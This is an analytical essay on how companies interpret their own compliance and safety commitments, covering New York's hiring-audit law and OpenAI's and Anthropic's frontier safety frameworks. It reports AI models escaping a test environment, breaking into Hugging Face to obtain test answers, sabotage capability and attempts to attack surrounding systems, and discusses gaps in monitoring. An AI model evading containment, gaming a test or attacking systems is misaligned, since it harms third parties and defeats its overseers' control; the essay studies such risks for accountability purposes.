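Some interviewees thought this was how it should work. They saw their role as providing information and believed product managers, who also have to consider cost and usefulness, should make the final decision. That division of labour is defensible for many products, but it works badly for a promise not to launch under certain conditions, because the promise only means something if someone can stop the launch.

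Legal requirements were the best source of leverage. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of executive disagreement. But relying on the law had drawbacks. After one company moved its team for explaining AI decisions to users into compliance, a member complained that the team now served the business and the regulators instead of the people using the products. A product manager said there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and skipping it carried no legal risk.

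So a new law can strengthen the part of a company's ethics work that it covers while leaving the rest with less support. The lawyers Waldman studied had reduced privacy to what the statutes required, and these employees were similarly limiting their own requests to those they knew would succeed.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of AI practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, and finds progress. In the early studies, testing a model for bias was usually the project of one motivated employee or a reaction to bad publicity. Since 2023, more companies have had regular procedures, staff with job titles for this work and, in some cases, performance targets for documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the field had come to take AI ethics more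 seriously.

Companies still gave this work lower priority than other AI development, according to more than 120 of the 161 studies. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where anti-discrimination law already applied, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Deng and colleagues think the symbolic compliance Edelman and Waldman described may already be emerging in AI.

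Their review mostly records what practitioners say. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so it's hard to know how much safer or fairer the products became. Companies' public statements aren't a reliable guide either, since daily work can be more rigorous than the advertising suggests. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI companies, many of whom valued careful scientific methods but advertised with hype that they privately disliked.

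### A hiring law that lets employers decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144 provides a count, which the interviews can't. Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. It allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

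The law's definition of covered software leaves room for interpretation, since it includes only software used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, read this phrase narrowly. Its rules cover employers that rely solely on the software's output, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

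When a recruiter considers both a software score and an applicant's experience, the employer needs an audit only if the score counts for more, even slightly. The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to publish it. The GDPR gives companies similar discretion. It lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests", but Ahlawat and colleagues, drawing on Waldman, point out that it barely describes what those are. The company's own professionals are therefore the first to define them.

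In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues measured what employers did with this freedom. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and others may have ignored their duty. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a condition the researchers named "null compliance". This is arguably worse for enforcement than a high rate of visible violations, which would at least show regulators where to look.

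Nearly all the audits that employers did post reported impact ratios above 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below that as a warning sign of discrimination. The impact ratio is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to conclude that the rules don't cover its software, so the posted audits may make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

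The city department that enforces the rules could have investigated the silent employers, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller judged its enforcement ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, which isn't surprising if applicants seldom know that software has scored them. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff failed to route three quarters of them to the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

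The auditors did not prove that these potential cases were violations. But both bodies looked at the same companies, so the comparison suggests that the low number of known violations depended at least as much on how hard the department had looked as on how employers behaved.

### What carries over to frontier AI developers

Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to the companies that build the largest AI models, which few of the 161 studies examined. Some of the findings probably do apply, because they depend little on the technology. Specialists tend to interpret a broad duty as the part they know how to handle, as Google's privacy team did with security. Reviewers who see a design only at the end of development will have trouble changing it. And if a company can decide privately that a rule doesn't cover a product, outsiders can't count how often it does so,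 which applies directly to a developer deciding whether a model falls under its safety framework.

Unlike these companies, AI developers write their own frameworks. An engineer who is unsure what a threshold means may be able to ask the person who drafted it, whereas the engineers Waldman studied worked several steps away from any legislator. Access to the drafter should prevent some honest misunderstandings. A developer can also rewrite a clause that becomes inconvenient, which no employer could do with Local Law 144.

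Staff at these developers are often committed to safety, and some joined for that reason. The climate study modestly supports the idea that this helps, since developers with stronger privacy attitudes reported better practices. But Waldman's privacy professionals and many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were committed too. What they mostly lacked was authority over the product. OpenAI and Anthropic give named people or groups a formal role in launch decisions, which is an advantage over most of the companies in these studies. At OpenAI, though, the safety group only makes recommendations. It would be more useful to know how often a recommendation has delayed a launch that executives wanted.

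The harms differ too. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from ordinary hiring decisions, but there is no comparable figure for catastrophes that haven't happened, so outsiders have to judge a developer by its tests and safeguards.

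## Deciding which models a clause covers and what it requires

Someone has to decide whether a safety framework covers a model before anyone can ask whether the company kept its promises about that model. Employers decided privately whether New York City's hiring law applied to them. AI developers decide whether promises they wrote themselves apply, and the answer often depends on one or two words.

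### Words that decide whether a duty applies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new deployments, and changes to existing ones, that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless a safeguards report already deals with the risks at that level. This includes frontier models and powerful internal agents. It can also include a change in the conditions of use, such as letting customers retrain a model, or a small update that turns out to be much more capable than expected. Some duties, including those in OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, are worded more narrowly.

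| Wording | Duty that depends on it | What can fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| "frontier model" | Capability tests before release | Lesser models with no unexpected gain in ability |
| "major deployments" | Publishing test results and the reasons for release | Releases that OpenAI considers minor |
| "large-scale internal deployment" | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Small trials, and perhaps test runs |
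| "in some cases internally" | Risk assessment under the Frontier Governance Framework | Internal uses that OpenAI doesn't count among those cases |

OpenAI names a few frontier models as examples, but doesn't specify how large "large-scale" is or what makes a deployment "major".

The interpretation of words like these mattered in two releases in spring 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. Google published the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental, a limited release to gather feedback, and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. Google said it had already tested the model for safety.

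In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the company's name for the same kind of document. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card.

Both companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publish reports on all new significant public releases. OpenAI's exclusion of GPT-4.1 is easier to defend, because the company had already tested and reported on stronger reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be the model that crossed a threshold. Google's "experimental" label is a weaker reason, because people can misuse a model whatever its developer calls it. If the point of a safety report is to inform the public about a model it can already use, Google's reading weakened the promise, though only for three weeks. Neither case is evidence that a company skipped its tests, but users could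 not check the results without a report.

### A clause about misaligned models

A dispute that began at OpenAI in February 2026 has a much fuller public record. It concerned a clause in the Preparedness Framework about models that reach the High threshold for cybersecurity.

Most of the protections for such models guard against criminals who might misuse them, but one guards against the model itself. For "large-scale internal deployment", the clause requires safeguards "against misalignment" that meet the High standard described in Appendix C.2 of the framework. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do. The clause covers internal use because a company's staff often give a model access to valuable systems. A model that is good at hacking could also be good at getting around the software that confines and monitors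 it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI has treated as High for cybersecurity. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of three hacking tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it had no definitive evidence that the model was over the threshold. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful, and wrote that the model "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported.

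OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High activated "the associated safeguards", and it did not claim that a precautionary rating carries fewer duties. But in a note near the end of the card, it said it had recently realized that the misalignment clause was ambiguous. The clause could be read as requiring these safeguards before internal deployment for every model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

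The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability and had relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan reported the group's argument that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote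 that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company drew this conclusion from the proxy tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed it. The California Attorney General's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

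### How each reading fits the text

Read literally, the clause requires misalignment safeguards for every model with High cyber capability before large-scale internal deployment. The wording supports this reading because it doesn't mention autonomy. The bullet point just above it limits the safeguards against misuse to "external deployment", so the drafters evidently wrote limits into these clauses when they wanted them.

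The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, however, in the next column of the same table, which describes the risks of a High model. One risk is that criminals could carry out many more cyberattacks. The other is that a model could bypass OpenAI's own controls, which the framework describes as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The column containing the clause is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a particular risk, the misalignment safeguards address the one that depends on autonomy.

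Two other passages count against OpenAI's reading. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has this ability and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity clause also required autonomy, it would add almost nothing to that rule. The literal reading gives the clause a separate effect, because models rated High in cybersecurity always need the safeguards, while those rated High in biology need them only if they are also autonomous. OpenAI could answer that the table lists only "potential" responses and that the cybersecurity clause makes one of them firm. That is possible, but it would be a roundabout way to draft a rule.

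Appendix C.2, which the clause cites, provides a stronger objection to the argument that a literal reading would have forced OpenAI to build pointless safeguards for a model that couldn't act alone. It lists several claims that a developer could establish to meet the duty, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. The suggested evidence is a set of autonomy tests showing that the model can't act alone in the way the threat model describes. Under the literal reading, OpenAI would only have had to show this about such a model, without building safeguards for it.

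In practice, therefore, the readings differ mostly in where they place the burden of proof, which matters a lot for a company without a robust test of autonomy. The literal reading requires OpenAI to show that a model lacks autonomy, while under OpenAI's reading the duty begins only once someone has evidence that the model is autonomous.

The literal reading is better, and is probably how an informed reader would have understood the text when OpenAI published it in April 2025. By that standard, OpenAI's note diluted the clause, though it may be a sincere account of what the drafters intended. But the clause applies to internal deployment, and OpenAI says it had been monitoring the internal use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for five months. The public learned of the narrower reading only after OpenAI's staff had started using the model.

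It's harder to call the release a breach, because a breach would have to fail the commitment on every reasonable reading. OpenAI's reading is weak but not absurd, and the framework leaves plenty of room for such readings. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the document requires and which it only encourages or allows, and reached the conclusion stated in the title. It is difficult to break a promise outright when it is written as a "guideline" and the developer chooses what evidence is good enough.

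Judging by what it published, OpenAI would probably not have met the requirement under the literal reading. It couldn't show with a robust test that the model lacked autonomy. Its monitoring of internal use reviewed the model's actions afterwards, which OpenAI conceded would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The framework also allows a developer to rely on evidence that a model is well aligned. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment but did not present this as meeting the High standard.

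### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous

Even on OpenAI's reading, the release complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The system card has evidence on both sides.

The model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks from start to finish, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured a sharp rise in the model's ability to sabotage AI research when instructed to. Apollo noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", which include the argument that a model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous.

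However, OpenAI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model still failed the scenario that most directly tested its ability to evade detection. The security company Irregular gave it a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short and did not test whether the model could avoid being caught. The framework's definition also requires more than working on code for many hours, since it includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

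The evidence neither shows nor rules out that the model was autonomous in the framework's sense, but OpenAI's definitions make its position awkward. One way to reach the High cyber threshold is to automate a complete operation against a reasonably hardened target. This overlaps heavily with long-range autonomy, which means carrying out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the automation of complete operations.

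OpenAI thus resolved two similar uncertainties in opposite directions in the same document. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy when it couldn't properly test for it. The safeguards against misuse were ready, after what the company described as months of work by several teams, but by its own account the safeguards against misalignment were not. This fits the prediction from legal endogeneity that companies will settle on readings that suit their launch schedules, although it doesn't prove that the schedule determined OpenAI's assumptions.

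### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's reading helped it less five months later, in July 2026, when the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and reached the internet. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High for cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model.

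The models reportedly operated independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Both of OpenAI's conditions appeared to be met for these newer models, but the intrusion doesn't prove that Johnston was right in February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was an older model.

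The clause might still not have applied, because it covers "large-scale internal deployment" and these models were taking a test. OpenAI's later account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), treats the two as different activities. The company explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not extend to every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin reported that the company admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

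OpenAI hasn't publicly argued that the clause excludes test runs. That would be a reasonable reading of the wording, but it would poorly serve the clause's purpose, which is to stop a capable model from getting past the company's controls. A model can do that from a test environment as well as from an employee's laptop. Tests may be riskier, since evaluators often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. OpenAI later said, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. If that's right, the company's models were under tighter control when customers used them than when its own evaluators did.

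Some of the failure had little to do with how anyone read the framework. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), writing to OpenAI in August with a group of states, said the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged missing or failing to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their environments. A stricter reading of the framework in February would have required OpenAI to already have working misalignment safeguards for internal use, but one can only guess whether those safeguards would have covered test environments in July.

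OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the text. By mid-August it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol could use tools during any evaluation or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). For Astra, an upcoming model, it required monitoring of any tool use at all. Under these rules, the monitoring requirement no longer depends on whether an activity counts as a deployment.

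### The dispute over the Critical threshold

The intrusion also raised the question of whether the models had passed the higher threshold, Critical. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

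Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Johnston agreed that a plain reading supported this, but said the flaws the models exploited might not have covered all levels of severity. A defender of OpenAI could therefore argue that the threshold requires something worse, such as complete control of a computer's operating system.

That objection is fair for the condition about flaws. Breaking into one company, even through several unknown flaws, doesn't show that a model can do the same to many critical systems. It is harder to argue that the models didn't meet the condition about novel attacks. They had the general goal of doing well on a test, and they worked out for themselves a strategy that involved breaking into another company. People could still disagree about whether the strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, because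 the framework defines neither term.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold, but promised a review and a technical report. Some delay was reasonable, since the company was still investigating. But the duty to halt begins when a model is Critical, so without a rating it was unclear whether OpenAI had to stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

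### Astra and the partial pause

Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the same threshold to Astra, which had played no part in the intrusion. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted network access.

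OpenAI's slowdown of Astra's release is the strongest evidence in the case that a commitment affected what a developer did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. According to a White House official, OpenAI told the government about it voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, thought the slowdown might be the first by a leading developer because of what its own model could do.

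OpenAI also acted sooner than the text required. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold, and in early August the company knew only that Astra might have reached it. In February it had resolved its uncertainty about autonomy in its own favor, but this time it took the cautious option, which delayed an important product.

OpenAI was less strict about what a halt involves. The pause was partial, since work that met the new requirements could continue. The clause's wording allows this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard or let outsiders check that it's high enough. OpenAI seems to have announced its new controls and the possible Critical rating on the same day, so even a full halt under the clause could have ended almost as soon as it began.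 Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 might well have expected a stricter halt.

Still, the pause held up substantial work. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company said the changes had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

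It isn't clear how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure its training systems. A company whose models have just broken into another business has good reasons to do that even without a safety framework. OpenAI was also under outside pressure from the attorneys general, who had sent their letter three days before the Astra announcement. The measures specific to Astra are easier to credit to the framework, because OpenAI introduced them when it found that the model might be Critical, and cited the threshold as its reason.

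On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Experts had tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. It also got a perfect score on a public test of exploit development. OpenAI suspected that material from that test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from more recent flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

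This evidence is impressive, but it doesn't obviously show that Astra could exploit flaws of every severity in many critical systems. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, based on the evidence taken "all together". So the phrase that Johnston thought might excuse the July models did not stop the company from applying the rating in September. This stricter reading of the threshold was sensible, because by the time there was proof across many systems, the model would already be extremely dangerous.

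It also makes a gap in OpenAI's account of the July intrusion harder to justify. In August, the company said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, but it has not said how the unreleased model that took part in the intrusion would rate by the standard it applied to Astra.

OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating and cleared it for release in the same announcement, saying its safeguards now sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. A small group of testers would get access to the most advanced hacking abilities first, followed by more people doing defensive work through a program called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a more restricted version, with monitoring that stops the model if it appears to be acting without authorization.

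OpenAI published test results in support. In a test that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July intrusion, that gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

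By the time of the formal rating, then, the duty to halt no longer had any practical effect. The framework may have worked as intended, since the safeguards were in place before the rating. But it could also mean that a company can delay a rating until it has no consequences. The August announcement supports the first explanation, because OpenAI accepted delays based on a possible rating. However, the framework sets no deadline for deciding, so a less careful company could put off the rating to avoid ever having to halt.

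Not everyone thought the delay was worthwhile. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted the limits would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), the head of one security firm said criminals already had similar abilities from freely available models, so restricting honest customers made matters worse. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the slowdown but said companies had shown "again and again" that nobody could simply trust them to do the right thing.

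In February, OpenAI read a clause in a way that let a launch go ahead, but in August it read a threshold in a way that delayed one. Before the August decision, the company had been through an intrusion that made headlines and brought letters from state officials. In the privacy studies, companies that had faced strong intervention from regulators were better at building privacy into their products, and outside pressure may similarly have made OpenAI more cautious. Two decisions are far too few to confirm this, and Astra's apparent abilities were also much greater than those of GPT-5.3-Codex, which could explain the extra caution by itself.

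### Records that could settle the dispute

Much of the evidence that would resolve these questions probably exists inside OpenAI. Under the framework, the company documents the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but the public has no right to do so.

The group's papers from before the February release would be the most useful evidence. If they show that staff had always read the misalignment clause as depending on autonomy, then OpenAI's note clarified a badly drafted sentence. If they show that staff had been preparing a safeguards report on misalignment and dropped the idea as the launch approached, then the note was closer to an excuse. OpenAI said only that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It did not say who noticed, or whether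 the model was already finished.

The autonomy evidence is also missing. OpenAI named one of its proxy tests as an example but did not state what score would have counted as long-range autonomy. Without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't tell how far short of it GPT-5.3-Codex fell. Similarly, OpenAI has not published a rating for the unreleased July model.

An official investigation could obtain these records, but the law may not cover every part of the case. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document that California law requires. If that was already true in February, the Midas Project may have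 been right about the clause but wrong about which document the law required OpenAI to follow.

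## Turning danger thresholds into tests

Evaluation teams often use proxy tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, as OpenAI did when it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. To apply a threshold, a developer chooses a threat scenario, a proxy test, a cut-off score, a rule for combining the results, and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Any of these choices can weaken the commitment without changing its wording.

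### From a sentence to a score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, documents these choices in unusual detail. One threshold in force at the time covered models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programs for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic concentrated its weapons research on biology, especially pandemics, because the consequences could be largest. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but a model mainly useful for chemical weapons could cross the threshold without any in-house test showing it. The company also admitted that it had a limited understanding of the likely attackers and what they would need from a model, partly because it couldn't access some of the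 relevant information.

One proxy test was a trial in which PhD-level experts, some of them with Claude's help, wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Each protocol could contain up to 18 critical failures. The trial measures planning but not laboratory skill, and experts disagree about how much of a barrier that skill is. A model could therefore do well in the trial but be of little use in a laboratory. It could also help with practical problems the trial didn't cover.

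Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 critical failures among people using the model in this trial would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the cut-off to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol. A model now has to be considerably more helpful before its result counts as a warning sign. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, and the reason for it may be sound. But a later model whose users averaged three failures would fall below the old cut-off and not the new one, and someone reading only the commitment wouldn't know that the cut-off had changed.

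Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It includes writing better prompts, allowing more attempts and building a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and helps it work through a long task. In one test of speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200-fold and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. By that estimate, changing the scaffold raised the model's result from about a day of expert work to more than a week.

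Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the tests were unlikely to have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

Some of Anthropic's choices made the tests stricter. It tested versions of Opus 4.6 from several points in training, including some that had no safety training and would not refuse dangerous requests. For its automated tests related to weapons, it reported the highest score any version achieved.

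### How the combination rule changes the answer

Suppose a developer has three independent tests for a dangerous capability. Each test catches 60 percent of the models that have crossed the threshold and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that haven't. The developer still needs a rule for how many tests must flag a model before it treats that model as dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
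|---|---|---|
| All three tests must trigger | 22% | 0.1% |
| At least two must trigger | 65% | 3% |
| Any one is enough | 94% | 27% |

Three independent tests might each have a 0.6 chance of triggering on a dangerous model. If all three must trigger, the chance of catching the model is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.94, because the developer misses the model only when all three tests do.

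Suppose that 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous. A developer that delays a launch only when all three tests indicate danger will miss about eight of them and almost never delay a safe model. A developer that acts on any single test will probably miss one at most, but will also flag about 24 of the 90 safe models. False alarms delay developers' launches, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on the public, so developers and the public have reason to prefer different rules.

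Real tests are seldom independent. If the same poor scaffold limits a dangerous model's performance on all three tests, they will tend to miss it together. In the extreme case where the tests always give the same result, every rule for combining them catches 60 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of safe ones, so the second and third tests add nothing.

A commitment to act when a model "has the ability" to do something doesn't specify how to decide from test results whether it does. Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A low score on a "rule-out" test indicates that the model lacks the capability, while a high score means only that the test can't rule it out. A "rule-in" test is harder and is meant to give positive evidence of the capability. If a single low score on a rule-out test were enough to clear a model, it would remain under suspicion only if it scored high on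 every such test. That would amount to the first rule in the table, which misses most dangerous models.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by considering "the totality of the evidence", and they treat the cut-offs for individual tests as reference points rather than fixed rules. This lets them disregard a faulty test, but outsiders can't work out in advance which results would count as a crossing.

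### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The threshold for AI that can do AI research best illustrates these choices. Anthropic worries that such models could speed up AI progress so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk couldn't keep up. Anthropic has defined this threshold in several ways.

| Policy dated | What a model must be able to do | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
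| March 2025, lower level | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Meet a stronger security standard than it had at the time, and write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| March 2025, upper level | Dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a measure of AI progress | Adopt security that could stop states from stealing the model |
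| February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue security research, monitor its own AI development, test models for misalignment and publish externally reviewed reports |
| July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or double the pace of AI progress | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) merged the two thresholds into one, close to the old upper threshold. A model that could replace every junior researcher would have crossed a threshold in 2025 but might not cross one under the new policy. As Williams and Freund point out, removing the lower threshold also removed the promise to write a case about misaligned models, and something similar remains only as a recommendation to the industry.

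That change reduces what the AI research threshold requires, but another part of the policy partly makes up for it. Anthropic now reports separately on the risk of sabotage by misaligned models, so that duty no longer depends on the difficult judgement of whether a model can automate research.

The current definition is more precise about what doubling means. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two such years of progress in one year, an 81-fold gain. The increase must also plausibly come largely from automated research rather than extra staff or hardware.

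This part of the definition is hard to apply before a launch, because the pace of progress only becomes visible over months. It helps that Anthropic can act on a doubling it merely expects. But it has to compare the pace with how fast AI would advance without significant help from AI, which gets harder to estimate as that help increases.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 by the 2025 definitions less than three weeks before replacing them. The model had roughly reached the cut-offs the company had set in advance for ruling out the lower level. It made a small language model train 34 times faster, against a cut-off of four times, and scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks with a cut-off of 0.6.

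The model did fall short on the harder part of one task, which was to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. It passed 66 percent of the tests and needed 90 percent. Anthropic concluded that the evaluations as a group were no longer useful for ruling anything out, although it could have cited this failure as proof that the model was below the threshold.

The decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it.

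Anthropic contacted the five respondents who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold and the others had become more pessimistic on reflection about what the model could do, so its final count was zero out of 16. Anthropic had reason to check, since several of the five had given other answers that seemed to contradict their view. But it didn't follow up on the eleven reassuring answers, so the check was much more likely to lower the count than to raise it.

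The company had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It said only that it would expect many, across most areas of its research, so the original five might not have been enough either.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey more closely, with access to the questions and some other unpublished material. It found that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold, so the accurate result was that 15 people placed it below and one hadn't answered the question.

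METR's more serious objection was that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 people had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher, the survey would have produced a count of zero. The wording may also have influenced their answers. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

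Earlier surveys had concentrated on the staff who used Claude most, while the Opus 4.6 survey deliberately included others. Anthropic did this because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. The median estimate in the new group was that Opus 4.6 raised productivity by 100 percent, which Anthropic described as more modest than in the earlier surveys.

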